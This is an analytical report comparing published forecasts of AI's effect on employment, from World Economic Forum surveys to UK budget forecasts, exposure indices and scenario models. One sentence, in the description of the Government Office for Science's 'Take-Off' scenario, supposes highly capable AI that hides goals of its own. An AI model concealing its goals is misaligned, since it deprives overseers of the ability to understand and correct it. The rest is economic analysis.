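Employers answered the survey for the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2023* (2023) when inflation was high and growth was weak. They named slower economic growth, shortages and rising costs of supplies, and the rising cost of living as the three main causes of net job losses, and AI was not among them. Half of the companies expected AI to create jobs and a quarter expected it to destroy them. Employers blamed digitalisation and automation for most of the 26 million jobs they expected to disappear from administration and record-keeping, but they expected every technology except two kinds of robot to add jobs on balance.

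The Forum also changed its method between 2023 and 2025. According to the *User Guide* to the 2023 edition, it calculated each role's growth from the role's share of a company's workforce at the time and its expected share in 2027. Since 2025 it has asked how much roles will grow or shrink. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose a company with 1,000 staff, 50 of them bookkeepers, expands to 1,200 staff, 54 of them bookkeepers. The number of bookkeepers rises by 8 per cent, but their share of the workforce falls by 10 per cent, from 5 to 4.5 per cent. The old calculation therefore probably overstated losses among companies that expected to grow.

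Wider coverage also brought in very large occupations. Farmworkers accounted for 35 million of the 78 million net new jobs forecast in the 2025 edition, and the Forum attributed their growth mainly to investment in cutting emissions and adapting to climate change. They do not explain the whole change from loss to gain, since the net gain without them would still have been 43 million. In the latest edition, agricultural workers gain only 12 million jobs. That drop of 23 million is larger than the 18 million jobs that employers expect AI to displace across all occupations.

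The economic outlook, the new question and the wider coverage all raised the 2025 result, and the published figures do not show how much each contributed. The change from −14 million to +78 million is therefore poor evidence that job prospects improved in those two years.

### The 2020 forecast for 2025

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* (2020) is the only one of the four whose forecast date has passed. It forecast 85 million jobs displaced and 97 million created by changes in the division of labour between people and machines, across 15 industries and 26 economies. No statistical agency records why each job appears or vanishes, so nobody can check either figure directly.

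The chapter does not show how the published job totals were calculated from the workforce shares that employers reported. Employers expected shrinking roles to fall from 15.4 to 9 per cent of their workforce and emerging roles to rise from 7.8 to 13.5 per cent. The fall of 6.4 percentage points is larger than the rise of 5.7, which suggests a small net loss, but the published totals show a net gain of 12 million jobs.

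The same employers also made a more testable forecast, that people and machines would spend equal amounts of time on work tasks by 2025. The World Economic Forum had reported the same expectation in 2018. It later said that employers in the 2020 survey had expected the machines' share to reach 47 per cent within five years. In 2023 companies estimated that share at 34 per cent, one point more than in 2020, and lowered their forecast to 42 per cent by 2027.

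For the 2025 edition, the Forum added a category for work that people and machines do together. Employers estimated that people did 47 per cent of tasks mainly alone, technology did 22 per cent, and the two shared 30 per cent. If half of the shared work is counted as done by machines, their share is 37 per cent. Reaching the 2020 forecast would require counting more than four-fifths of it. Automation was therefore clearly slower than employers had planned, at least by their own later estimates, and it probably displaced fewer than the 85 million jobs they had expected.

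The survey's record on particular jobs is mixed. In 2020, employers expected to need fewer data-entry clerks, secretaries and bookkeeping clerks. They still expected these roles to shrink when surveyed for the 2023 edition, which fits a slow decline. In 2020 they also expected to need fewer factory workers, but by 2025 they named demographic change as a reason to need more. The 2023 edition forecast moderate growth for graphic designers, but as image generators improved, the 2025 edition placed them just outside the ten fastest-declining jobs.

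Employers overestimated in 2020 how quickly they would automate, but that does not mean they are overestimating now. In 2020 they expected people to keep their advantage in reasoning, communicating and making decisions, and they had little reason to doubt this given the office software of the time. AI can now do office work that takes a person a whole day, so employers also failed to foresee which tasks they would be able to automate.

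### Can large companies forecast the world's jobs?

Companies with 500 or more employees may be a poor guide to smaller ones. The Forum chose them because it considers questions about future jobs and skills most relevant to companies with a significant share of employment. That is a sensible reason for surveying them, but it does not justify applying their answers to employees of small firms, as the calculation does. The resulting error could go in either direction. Large companies tend to adopt new technology sooner, which would make the forecast of displaced jobs too high for small firms. But a small shop may also close because a large competitor has automated, and a survey of large employers would not count the jobs lost there.

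The main advantage of the World Economic Forum's survey is that executives know their own plans, which exposure ratings leave out. *Appendix A* to the 2018 edition states that the survey aimed to capture executives' "current planning and projections". The survey does this well, and its finding that large employers intend to cut clerical roles has held through all four editions.

Adding up employers' plans creates another problem, because companies compete with each other. If two supermarket chains each plan to hire 10 per cent more staff by winning the other's customers, at least one of them will fall short, yet the Forum's method counts both plans. The survey also misses companies that do not exist yet, which may create many of the jobs. The Forum has no model of the whole economy, which would at least require total sales to match total spending. Nor does it work out how wages would respond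 if employers could not find the nurses and builders they want, or how much displaced cashiers would cut their spending.

It also doesn't compare the new jobs with the number of people who will want one. A net gain of 89 million could still leave more people unemployed if the workforce grows by more than that. The IMF's Kirti estimated that developing Asia alone needs 150 million new jobs over ten years, while the Forum's gain is for the whole world over five.

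## What do national governments forecast?

Governments need job forecasts because tax receipts and benefit spending depend on how many people work and what they earn. British public bodies published several studies of AI and jobs in 2026, with very different results. The independent Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the forecasts for the government's budgets, gives AI a small role in its *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published in October, where AI adds 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures, and in two of them unemployment reaches or exceeds recession levels. Neither body has forecast how many jobs AI will remove.

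### An assessment that stops at exposure

In January 2026 the UK government's new AI and Future of Work Unit published its first assessment, which reviewed existing research and made no forecast. Its main figure is the IMF's estimate that around 70 per cent of British workers are in exposed occupations. The breakdown is less alarming than the total, because Britain's above-average exposure is all in jobs with high complementarity, which AI is less likely to replace. These jobs employ 35 per cent of the country's workers, compared with an average of 26 per cent across advanced economies. About 32 per cent of British workers are in exposed jobs with low complementarity, the same as the average.

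The unit warned that researchers have not extensively checked exposure indices against what later happened to jobs. It also listed what it could not yet find out:

- whether AI, and not some other change in the economy, is causing employment or earnings to change
- which occupations and groups of people face the greatest risk or opportunity
- how many new jobs will offset any losses
- how quickly workers can move to new or redesigned jobs
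- how the tasks within occupations are changing

These are most of the steps between an exposure score and an unemployment figure. The hypothetical group of 1,000 bookkeepers could gain 60 jobs or lose 300 depending on the answers, which the unit chose not to guess.

On productivity, the unit quoted an OECD estimate that AI could add 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth over the next decade. It also cited experiments in which AI sped up writing by 59 per cent, software development by 56 per cent and consulting by 25 per cent. The unit noted that these experiments took place before AI agents and the newer reasoning models were in use. But they involved clearly specified tasks in controlled settings, and a firm has to reorganise its work before it sees a similar gain.

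The assessment also shows how quickly official evidence goes out of date. The unit wrote that the length of task AI agents can complete doubles about every seven months. In June the Government Office for Science reported that the longest software task a leading model could complete with a success rate of about 50 per cent had grown from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is a doubling about every three months. Policymakers relying on the January figure would expect far slower progress. However, the June measure covers only software engineering and allows for failure about half the time, so it does not show that office work in general is becoming automatable at the same speed.

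### London's workers on the ILO's scale

*London's workforce exposure to generative artificial intelligence* (Dwan-O'Reilly, 2026), a paper from London's city government, applied the ILO's 2025 index to British employment data from 2022 to 2024. It found that 46 per cent of London's workers, almost 2.4 million people, are in exposed occupations, compared with 38 per cent in the country as a whole. Around 313,000 Londoners, or 6 per cent of the city's workers, are in the highest of the four exposure levels, where AI could automate most tasks. Another 748,000 are in the next level down.

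The British government and London's government published figures of 70 and 38 per cent for the same country within three months of each other. Both are correct by their own definitions, since the first uses the IMF's ranking and the second uses the ILO's fixed standard.

The London figures separate workers whose jobs may change from those whose jobs may disappear. About 51 per cent of the city's graduates work in exposed occupations, but only 5 per cent are in the top level of exposure. Among workers whose highest qualification is A-levels, the exams that British pupils take at 18, 9 per cent are in the top level. Almost nine in ten workers in that level do administrative or clerical work. In both finance and the information and communication industry, 77 per cent of workers are exposed, mostly in the middle levels. Few jobs in health and education are exposed, but the two sectors employ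 almost 43,000 people in the top level because hospitals and schools also need office staff.

About 52 per cent of workers aged 16 to 29 are in exposed occupations, compared with 47 per cent of those aged 30 to 49. Dwan-O'Reilly points out that many exposed administrative jobs are a first step towards professional careers. If AI removes them, fewer people could have the experience to do senior work years later, even though senior jobs are less exposed.

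He describes the scores as an early warning, not a forecast of job losses. They reflect what AI could do in early 2025, and he expects later progress to increase the scale and speed of the effects more than it changes the ranking of occupations. That expectation is reasonable for office work but weaker for transport, which looks safe on an index of generative AI but not on one that includes self-driving vehicles. In 2019, the Office for National Statistics estimated that several transport occupations had a fairly high probability of automation.

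Forecasts can gain deadlines when they are cited. The study's introduction, for example, attributes to the IMF a prediction that AI could affect about 70 per cent of British jobs "within the next five years", but the IMF staff note it cites gives no such deadline.

### What the budget forecast includes

Unlike the government's AI unit, the Office for Budget Responsibility cannot wait for better evidence before making a forecast. The law requires it to assess whether the government is likely to meet its borrowing targets, and the main target currently applies to 2029–30. It therefore needs a single figure each for growth, earnings and unemployment in every year up to 2031–32.

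The OBR's October forecast accounts for AI through its effect on productivity. The OBR expects productivity growth to rise from 0.7 per cent in 2027 to 1.1 per cent in 2031, and the 0.2 points from AI would be a little under a fifth of the 2031 rate. It calls the scale and timing of the effect "highly uncertain". Its estimate is half the lowest figure in the OECD's range and well below the half a point a year that Georgieva expects AI to add to world growth.

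The gap between the estimates matters for the budget. In November 2025 the OBR calculated that if productivity grew 0.5 points a year faster than forecast, borrowing would be about £50 billion lower in 2030–31, and if it grew 0.5 points slower, borrowing would be about £40 billion higher. The middle of the OECD's range is 0.6 points above the OBR's figure for AI. If everything else in the forecast stayed the same, using the OECD's figure would reduce borrowing by more than £50 billion a year, compared with the £15 billion margin by which the government is on course to meet its main target.

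The OBR found it hard to separate any effect of AI from other changes in recent data. Output per worker in information and communication grew by 7.6 per cent a year between late 2024 and mid-2026, compared with 5.6 per cent before the pandemic. In professional, scientific and technical services, growth rose from 1.1 to 3.7 per cent. Such an effect should appear first in these industries, but growth also rose from 1.1 to 3.2 per cent in hotels and restaurants, where AI probably contributed little. The share of businesses using at least one kind of AI doubled in two years, to 30 per cent in September 2026.

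The central forecast is for unemployment to average 5.0 per cent in 2026 and 2027, or roughly 1.8 million people in Britain's labour force of about 36 million. In March 2026 the OBR judged that the recent rise in unemployment was probably due to a weak economy and would reverse, with the rate falling to 4.1 per cent by 2030. It added that the effect of technologies such as AI on the labour market was not yet clear, and worked out what would happen if its judgement was wrong.

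### A scenario of technological unemployment

One of the four alternatives in the March forecast, called "technological displacement", assumes that new technology replaces workers and that many of them do not find other jobs. Once the economy has recovered, unemployment settles at 5.5 per cent instead of 4.1 per cent. The difference is about half a million people, more than the largest rise in the Tony Blair Institute's main scenario (340,000), and it does not fade as new kinds of work appear.

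In this scenario, GDP is the same as in the central forecast, because the remaining workers produce enough extra to make up for those who have left. Out of every 100 people in the labour force, 94.5 have jobs instead of 95.9, so each worker must produce about 1.5 per cent more.

95.9 ÷ 94.5 = 1.015

In the central forecast, AI adds 0.2 points a year, which would add up to that much in seven or eight years. Half a million people could therefore end up without work, even without a large rise in productivity, if the rest of the economy failed to create jobs for them. The scenario assumes that it would fail but does not explain why.

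The OBR also assumes that pay does not rise with productivity, so the whole gain goes to profits. Because wages are taxed more heavily than profits, the government then collects less from an economy of the same size. Budget forecasters worry about AI partly because of this possible loss of revenue, which other bodies seldom mention. The OBR's long-term report on the public finances (2026) includes a separate analysis of AI, labour's share of income and tax receipts.

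In another alternative, higher employment costs also push the lasting unemployment rate to 5.5 per cent, but productivity does not rise, so GDP falls. A third is an ordinary downturn in which unemployment peaks at 6.8 per cent in 2026–27 and returns to 4.1 per cent by 2030–31. The OBR's highest unemployment figure therefore comes from a recession, not from AI. The OBR gave none of the alternatives a probability.

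### Five versions of 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises ministers and civil servants, writes scenarios so that departments can test their policies against very different futures. Officials drew up the first set in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI will be and how widely people will use it, and gave each a low and a high outcome for 2030. They discarded the combinations that made no sense, leaving 13 of 32, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative.

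For the June 2026 update, the office kept the general method and rewrote the scenarios. It also made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, to avoid confusing how much people use AI with how it affects their jobs. Each uncertainty has a score from 1 to 5, where 1 is the lowest plausible outcome. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of mid-2026.

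| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Displacement | Effect on jobs in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Losses or less hiring, mainly in the most junior roles and a few sectors |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | Significant layoffs in exposed sectors; most people find new work, often for less pay |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Unemployment stable, many new roles, pay rising |
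| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Unemployment at recession levels; half of those replaced find new jobs |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Unemployment above recession levels, with rapid economic growth |

In two pairs of scenarios, AI is equally capable but has very different effects on jobs. In one pair, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progress slows after 2028. In Slow Burn, legal worries and public opposition lead employers to limit what AI may do on its own. In Open Frontier, businesses can cheaply adapt powerful models that anyone may download, and many firms in technology, finance and professional services lay off junior staff and some middle managers.

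The second pair of scenarios is more important because AI in both can automate most work that can be done remotely. In Augmented Growth, law and custom keep people involved in most tasks, and there is too little computing power to automate everything. Most firms use AI to produce more and do not cut staff drastically. Pay rises quickly for people who work with AI, and their spending creates jobs in sectors such as hospitality and construction. In Transformation Economy, most firms automate many remote roles from 2029 onwards. Entry-level hiring collapses in many sectors, and falling wages reduce consumer spending. The drop in spending cancels almost all the growth AI would otherwise have brought, partly because much of the profit goes to companies abroad.

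The Government Office for Science cites mixed evidence on whether AI will replace human work. In one analysis, 79 per cent of conversations with the coding assistant Claude Code were automation, where the software does the work, and 21 per cent were augmentation. In another study, 90 per cent of people preferred advice they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. Neither finding measures the effect on employment, but the first suggests that firms will hand over whole tasks once they can, and the second that customers may not let them.

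Take-Off has the most capable AI, which outperforms human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and hides goals of its own. As in Transformation Economy, only half of displaced workers find new jobs, but the economy grows as fast as in the post-war boom. Owners of assets spend heavily on luxury goods and companies invest in further automation, so growth no longer depends on most people having wages to spend.

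### How many jobs the worst scenarios imply

None of the scenarios includes an estimate of the number of jobs lost. "Recession levels" could mean many things, but British unemployment reached 8.4 per cent after the 2008 financial crisis. In a labour force of 36 million, that is 3 million people, about 1.5 million more than under the OBR's March forecast of 4.1 per cent for 2030. If only half of the displaced workers have found new jobs, about 3 million people must have lost theirs.

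1.5 million ÷ 0.5 = 3 million

These happen to match the totals in the Tony Blair Institute's whirlwind scenario, but the losses come much faster. Transformation Economy begins in 2029 and describes the situation in 2030, so it implies well over a million lost jobs a year, several times the institute's peak. This is a rough calculation from a vague phrase. The Government Office for Science claims in the same words in both of the worst scenarios that half of the displaced would find work, but it offers no evidence for this.

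The office did not assign probabilities to the five scenarios, so mass unemployment in two of them does not imply a 40 per cent chance of it. The office aimed for variety, and added Augmented Growth in 2026 partly to balance risks with opportunities. It also left out anything the British government might do in response, such as retraining, tax changes or limits on automation, so that departments could use the scenarios to test policies. The worst scenarios are therefore probably worse than what the same technology would produce in practice.

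The paper also generally assumes that more capable AI leads to more adoption. It acknowledges that regulation, cost or organisational habits could prevent this, in which case fewer workers would lose their jobs.

Each scenario ends in 2030 but has a short outlook to 2040, and all five outlooks allow for more displacement later. Even in Augmented Growth, where the economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, the authors warn that the customs and laws that keep people involved may stop applying to a growing range of occupations. Growth of a third in ten years averages about 2.9 per cent a year, roughly twice the average rate in the OBR's forecast up to 2031–32.

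### Baselines and extremes

The OBR's forecast and the scenarios both cover 2030 and come from public bodies that had access to much the same research. The table lists them with the other British studies.

| Body | Main figure | Method | Horizon | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK government, AI unit | About 70 per cent of workers exposed | Review of research, using the IMF's index | None | Evidence gives no clear answers yet |
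| Dwan-O'Reilly | 46 per cent of London's workers exposed | ILO index applied to job data | None | An early signal, not a forecast |
| OBR, central forecast | AI adds 0.2 points a year to productivity growth | Economic model and judgement | 2031–32 | Highly uncertain |
| OBR, displacement scenario | Unemployment settles at 5.5 per cent instead of 4.1 | Assumed change to the central forecast | 2030–31 | No probability given |
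| Government Office for Science | No figure; recession-level unemployment or worse in two of five scenarios | Expert workshops and judgement | 2030 | Not predictions; no probabilities |

The forecast and the scenarios differ partly because they serve different purposes. The OBR's central forecast is the middle of a range of possible outcomes, so the OBR could believe there is a small risk of disaster without changing that forecast. For example, if there were a 10 per cent chance that AI would push unemployment to 8.4 per cent in 2030 and a 90 per cent chance that the rate would be 4.1 per cent, the middle outcome would still be 4.1 per cent. The average would be about 4.5 per cent, which would mean about 150,000 more people out of work.

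The OBR publishes ranges around its forecasts, but it bases many of them on its past errors and assumes that future errors will be similar. Nothing in that record resembles AI that can do most remote office work, so the ranges cannot show how likely such AI is. The OBR writes that the uncertainties are probably different from those of the past. Its probabilities therefore leave out the extreme outcome, which the other official body describes without giving a probability.

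Bodies that don't have to forecast for a budget don't always publish alarming numbers. The Government Office for Science, for example, was free to publish a count of lost jobs and chose not to. In the United States, minority-party staff on the Senate's health and labour committee estimated in an October 2025 report that nearly 100 million American jobs were at risk, well over half the total. They based the estimate on ratings by ChatGPT. As with IPPR's worst case, the size of the figure depends on assuming that employers will use AI for everything it could do. Nobody has to use the figure to set tax rates or reconcile it with actual employment in a later forecast.

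In Britain, the Treasury and the science and technology department set up the AI Economics Institute (2026) to gather evidence on AI's economic effects and build models that turn assumptions about the technology into results for the whole economy. Its June prospectus contains no forecast. In it, the institute criticises existing models for relying on untested assumptions about how fast firms adopt AI, how easily it replaces workers, where those workers go and how demand responds, and notes that small changes in these assumptions can greatly alter the results.

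The institute plans to develop scenarios for the short, medium and long term, and to work with the Government Office for Science and the Bank of England. It also wants to link official statistics with private companies' data on how customers use AI models. Researchers could use the linked data to see which firms have handed work over to AI and what happened to the people who used to do it.

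## Why are the numbers so far apart?

The main published figures range from 89 million more jobs worldwide to 8 million fewer in Britain. They differ in what they count, the period they cover and whether they allow for new jobs.

| Body | Date | Headline figure | What it counts | Horizon | Gross or net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 2013 | 47 per cent of American jobs | Jobs in occupations with a high probability of automation | Perhaps a decade or two | Gross |
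| OECD | 2016 | 9 per cent of jobs in 21 countries | Workers whose own tasks put them at high risk | As for Frey and Osborne | Gross |
| OECD | 2023 | 27 per cent of jobs | Jobs in occupations that rely on many automatable skills | None | Gross |
| IMF | January 2024 | 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, 60 per cent in advanced economies | Jobs in the upper half of a ranking by exposure | None | Neither |
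| IPPR | March 2024 | Up to 8 million British jobs | All the working time AI could save, as lost jobs | None | Gross, with no new jobs |
| Tony Blair Institute | November 2024 | 1 to 3 million British jobs | Private-sector jobs displaced | About 2050 | Gross |
| ILO | 2025 | 25 per cent of jobs worldwide, 3.3 per cent in the top band | Jobs above a fixed level of exposure | None | Neither |
| OBR | March 2026 | British unemployment of 5.5 per cent instead of 4.1 | People out of work | 2030 | Net |
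| Government Office for Science | June 2026 | Recession-level unemployment or worse in two of five scenarios | People out of work | 2030 | Net |
| World Economic Forum | December 2026 | 89 million more jobs worldwide | Employers' plans under five trends | 2032 | Net |

The IMF and the ILO count jobs that AI could affect and do not estimate how many will be lost, so their figures are neither gross nor net.

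### The figures in British jobs

IPPR worked with a British workforce of 33 million, and the calculations here use the same total. The IMF's averages for advanced economies then give:

0.60 × 33 million = 19.8 million exposed jobs

0.33 × 33 million = 10.9 million exposed jobs with low complementarity

The 10.9 million figure is the number of jobs that AI may harm, roughly half of those exposed to it. The IMF's figures specifically for Britain are 70 per cent of jobs exposed and 32 per cent that AI may harm, or 23 million and 10.6 million jobs.

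In the ILO's 2025 index, the top band holds 9.6 per cent of women's jobs and 3.5 per cent of men's in high-income countries. If women hold half of all jobs, that comes to:

(0.096 + 0.035) ÷ 2 × 33 million = 2.2 million jobs

The ILO's 2023 figure of 5.5 per cent is equivalent to 1.8 million British jobs. Its widest category, jobs with some exposure, covers 38 per cent of British workers, or 12.5 million. IPPR and the Tony Blair Institute give their results as numbers of British jobs, which the table converts to percentages.

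| Figure | Per cent of 33 million | British jobs |
|---|---|---|
| IMF, exposed (average for advanced economies) | 60 | 19.8 million |
| ILO, some exposure | 38 | 12.5 million |
| IMF, exposed with low complementarity | 33 | 10.9 million |
| IPPR, full displacement | 24 | 7.9 million |
| IPPR, central | 13 | 4.4 million |
| Tony Blair Institute, upper end | 9 | 3 million |
| ILO, top band | 6.5 | 2.2 million |
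| Tony Blair Institute, lower end | 3 | 1 million |
| IPPR, full augmentation | 0 | 0 |

Only the rows from IPPR and the Tony Blair Institute are counts of lost jobs. The IMF's figure of 10.9 million jobs is not, because it depends on where the researchers split a ranking. The ILO's 2.2 million has a firmer meaning, because AI could do most of the tasks in those jobs, but it is not a count of losses either.

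The World Economic Forum's figure cannot be meaningfully converted into a British one. Britain has about 2.2 per cent of the 1.5 billion jobs covered, and that share of the 89 million gain is nearly 2 million extra British jobs. But employers expect much of the gain to be in farming and construction. Applying the same share to the 0.4 million net jobs that employers attribute to AI gives fewer than 9,000 British jobs, an estimate far more precise than the survey can support.

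Global averages also mislead when applied to one country. The ILO's worldwide 3.3 per cent would put 1.1 million British jobs in the top band. That is half the estimate above, because office work makes up a larger share of jobs in Britain than in the world as a whole. Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent would mean 15.5 million British jobs, but it reflects the American mix of occupations and what researchers thought computers could do in 2013. Estimating unemployment from lost jobs also requires an assumption about how many displaced workers find other work.

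### The unit of analysis

A single study can produce very different totals from the same ratings. In IPPR's study, about 22 million British workers have highly exposed jobs, the exposed hours equal the work of 19.5 million people, and the hours AI would save equal the work of 7.9 million.

Estimates also depend on whether they count workers or wages. Murugan and colleagues found that office and knowledge work makes up 61 per cent of employment in the United States but 74 per cent of wages. In India the shares are 14 and 30 per cent. A body that reported the share of wages exposed to AI would publish a higher number for both countries, and the American figure would be about two and a half times India's instead of more than four times.

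### The cut-off

The number of "exposed jobs" depends on how much exposure researchers decide is enough. Murugan and colleagues quote the best-known American study, by Eloundou and others, in which 80 per cent of workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models, and about 19 per cent could have at least half affected.

In *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025, since revised to include AI models from 2026), Henseke, Davies and colleagues tested a stricter definition on British jobs. They asked AI models how likely it was that generative AI would cut the time a task takes by at least 25 per cent, then raised the requirement to 50 per cent. The share of jobs scoring above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 29 to 4 per cent, or from 9.6 million to 1.3 million jobs in a workforce of 33 million. The order of the jobs hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.91 between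 the two rankings of workers.

The models may not apply a percentage requirement very literally. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 0.38 with a 25 per cent requirement and 0.39 with a 50 per cent one, although it should have fallen because fewer tasks can meet the stricter requirement.

The choice of cut-off can also create a gap between groups. In the ILO's index, women in high-income countries are almost three times as likely as men to have a job in the top exposure band. When Henseke and colleagues ranked British workers from least to most exposed, women and men had almost the same average rank, differing by at most two percentile points in any model. The methods differ, but both results can be right. Women do much of the clerical work at the top of the ILO's scale and probably much of the care work lower down, so they can be overrepresented in the top band without being more exposed on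 average.

### The rater

Henseke and colleagues measured how much the choice of AI model matters. They paired 44 work activities, such as writing long documents or moving heavy objects, with 25 groups of occupations to make 1,100 combinations. Nine models from three companies rated every combination, following the same instructions. The researchers then weighted each model's ratings in the same way, by how important 5,784 British workers said each activity was in their own jobs.

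The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 was less than 0.1 per cent with one model and 38 per cent with another. On the workforce used above, the number of highly exposed jobs could be below 33,000 or as high as 12.5 million, depending only on the choice of model.

The models agreed much more closely on how jobs rank by exposure. The correlation between any two models' rankings of the 1,100 combinations was between 0.74 and 0.92. All nine put higher-skilled occupations at least 31 percentile points above lower-skilled ones and ranked physical strength and stamina as the two least exposed activities. To find out what changes the ranking, the researchers varied one factor at a time.

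| What changed | Agreement on the ranking (1 = identical) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, same model run again | 0.96 (Gemini 1.5 Pro), 0.89 (GPT-4o) |
| Wording of the instructions | 0.85 |
| Version of OpenAI's model | 0.84 |
| Company | 0.76 |
| Version of Google's model | 0.75 |

Switching between versions of Google's model changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model. Researchers who check their results with a competitor's model, but not with other versions of the model they used, may therefore underestimate how much the results depend on the choice of model.

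Averaging the ratings of all nine models raised their reliability to 0.96, from 0.75 with one model. But averaging cannot remove an error that all the models share, and they may well share one, because they learned from many of the same texts, including years of articles about which jobs AI will take. Henseke and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with workers' own reports of using AI. In pairs of one worker who used AI and one who did not, the user had the higher exposure score about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. That is useful but far from precise, and the same articles may have influenced the workers.

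The choice of model can also change a study's conclusion. Henseke and colleagues examined whether employers posted fewer online vacancies in exposed occupations after the release of ChatGPT. Once they accounted for whether jobs could be done remotely, seven models showed a rise, two showed a small fall, and the combined result was indistinguishable from no change. Skills England, a government agency, had a similar problem when it used language models to classify skills. Repeated runs of the same instructions gave significantly different scores, and the agency revised its procedures.

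Both British think tanks tuned a model to match their researchers' own ratings. This prevents the most extreme results, but the estimates then depend on a few people's judgement of what counts as exposed. Human ratings are not definitive. In Eloundou's study, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed on 66 per cent of 2,087 work activities.

### Different measures, different occupations

The ranking is less stable when researchers change the whole method. The table gives the correlations that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues calculated between American pay and seven exposure measures. A positive correlation means that better-paid occupations tend to be more exposed.

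| Measure | Main method | Correlation with pay |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Expert labels extended by a statistical model | −0.56 |
| Brynjolfsson and others, 2018 | Public ratings of suitability for machine learning | −0.07 |
| Septiandri and others, 2024 | Text of patents | 0.18 |
| Webb, 2020 | Text of patents | 0.27 |
| ILO, 2023 | ChatGPT's ratings of tasks | 0.28 |
| Eloundou and others, 2024 | Ratings by people and GPT-4 | 0.42 |
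| Felten and others | AI uses matched to human abilities | 0.54 |

The top five occupations also differ, with Frey and Osborne, Brynjolfsson, and Webb identifying engineering or low-skilled manual jobs, and Felten and Eloundou identifying analytical ones. The measures cover different technologies, from the machine learning of the early 2010s to chatbots, which probably explains much of the disagreement. In Henseke's study, the British ranking correlates at 0.80 with the index behind the IMF's figures, about 0.75 with Eloundou's, and −0.58 with Frey and Osborne's. Measures that focus on generative AI, or on the abilities it draws on, mostly agree about who is exposed.

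*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares six models of jobs' exposure to AI with one of its own, based on how people used Anthropic's and OpenAI's chatbots in 2025. The models' predictions varied widely, but in every model published since 2020, exposure rose with pay. For career advice, the paper averages five of the models and finds that healthcare jobs offer the best combination of high pay and low exposure.

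An average of this kind reduces the influence of any one method's quirks, but it can also blend forecasts about different technologies. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues averaged the measures in their review, and the resulting list of most exposed occupations mixed demanding intellectual jobs with low-skilled ones, so it does not describe the effect of any particular technology.

### The horizon

IPPR's central scenario, in which 4.4 million jobs are lost, has no date, so the yearly rate of loss depends on the period a reader assumes. Over five years it would be 880,000 a year, almost twice the 450,000 redundancies that British employers make in an average year. Over 25 years it would be 176,000 a year.

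Allowing for their different time spans also brings two of the forecasts closer. Employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expect AI to displace 18 million of 1.5 billion jobs in five years. In the Tony Blair Institute's main scenario, AI displaces 1.5 million British jobs by about 2050.

18 million ÷ 1.5 billion ÷ 5 years = 0.24 per cent of jobs a year

1.5 million ÷ 33 million ÷ 25 years = 0.18 per cent of jobs a year

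The two results are close, although one body announced a gain in jobs and the other a loss. They cover different countries and kinds of employer, so the similarity may be partly coincidence. But both rates are small compared with ordinary redundancies in Britain, which affect about 1.4 per cent of workers a year.

### Gross and net

Employers surveyed by the World Economic Forum expect AI to displace 18 million jobs and create slightly more. The Forum could have written a bleaker headline from the same answers by reporting only the losses.

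A forecaster who wants a net figure has to assume how fast new work appears. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate for the United States by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. New tasks for people roughly kept pace with automated tasks between 1947 and 1987, but only about one new task appeared for every two automated between 1987 and 2017. A forecaster who assumes the earlier rate would conclude that automation causes no overall loss of work, while one who assumes the later rate would conclude that half of the automated work is never replaced. Neither period included a technology that could write, program and hold a conversation, so both rates may be poor guides to the effect of AI.

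### The assumed pace of AI

Most of the estimates above describe AI at one moment or assume a single path for it. Korinek and colleagues built a model of the American economy in which the user can change how fast AI improves and spreads, and see the projected effects by the start of 2030. They worked out three scenarios (modest, substantial and extreme) and gave none of them a probability.

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive workers (managers, professionals, sales and office staff) have about 62 per cent of American jobs, and AI can affect only their tasks. Everyone else, from electricians to cleaners, does work that AI does not touch directly. The calculation then goes through these steps:

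1. The share of all tasks that AI can affect, multiplied by the share of that work for which people actually use it, gives the share of work done with AI.
2. AI makes this work cheaper, which raises productivity. Firms respond by investing more, for instance in computers, which raises output further.
3. AI takes over part of the work completely and helps a person with the rest. Some new tasks for people appear, all of them in cognitive jobs.
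4. Firms need fewer cognitive workers. Their pay falls relative to other workers' pay, but only gradually, so firms also lay people off.
5. Laid-off workers look for jobs in both groups, but find it harder to get one outside their own.

In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 per cent of tasks, and people use it for 40 per cent of that work, so it is involved in 12 per cent of all work. It makes that work 57 per cent more productive. Since workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the model gives a productivity gain of about 3 per cent for the whole economy (0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57):

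0.60 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

Output rises by more than that, 8.3 per cent, because firms have nearly 14 per cent more capital.

| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect, per cent | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of that work for which people use AI, per cent | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| All work done with AI, per cent | 4 | 12 | 30 |
| Gain in productivity on that work, per cent | 35 | 57 | 123 |
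| Share of that work fully automated, per cent | 50 | 75 | 90 |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI, per cent | +1.6 | +8.3 | +32.4 |
| Cognitive jobs since mid-2026, per cent | −0.5 | −3.9 | −21.5 |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers, per cent | 2.9 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Unemployment, all workers, per cent | 3.9 | 4.6 | 11.9 |

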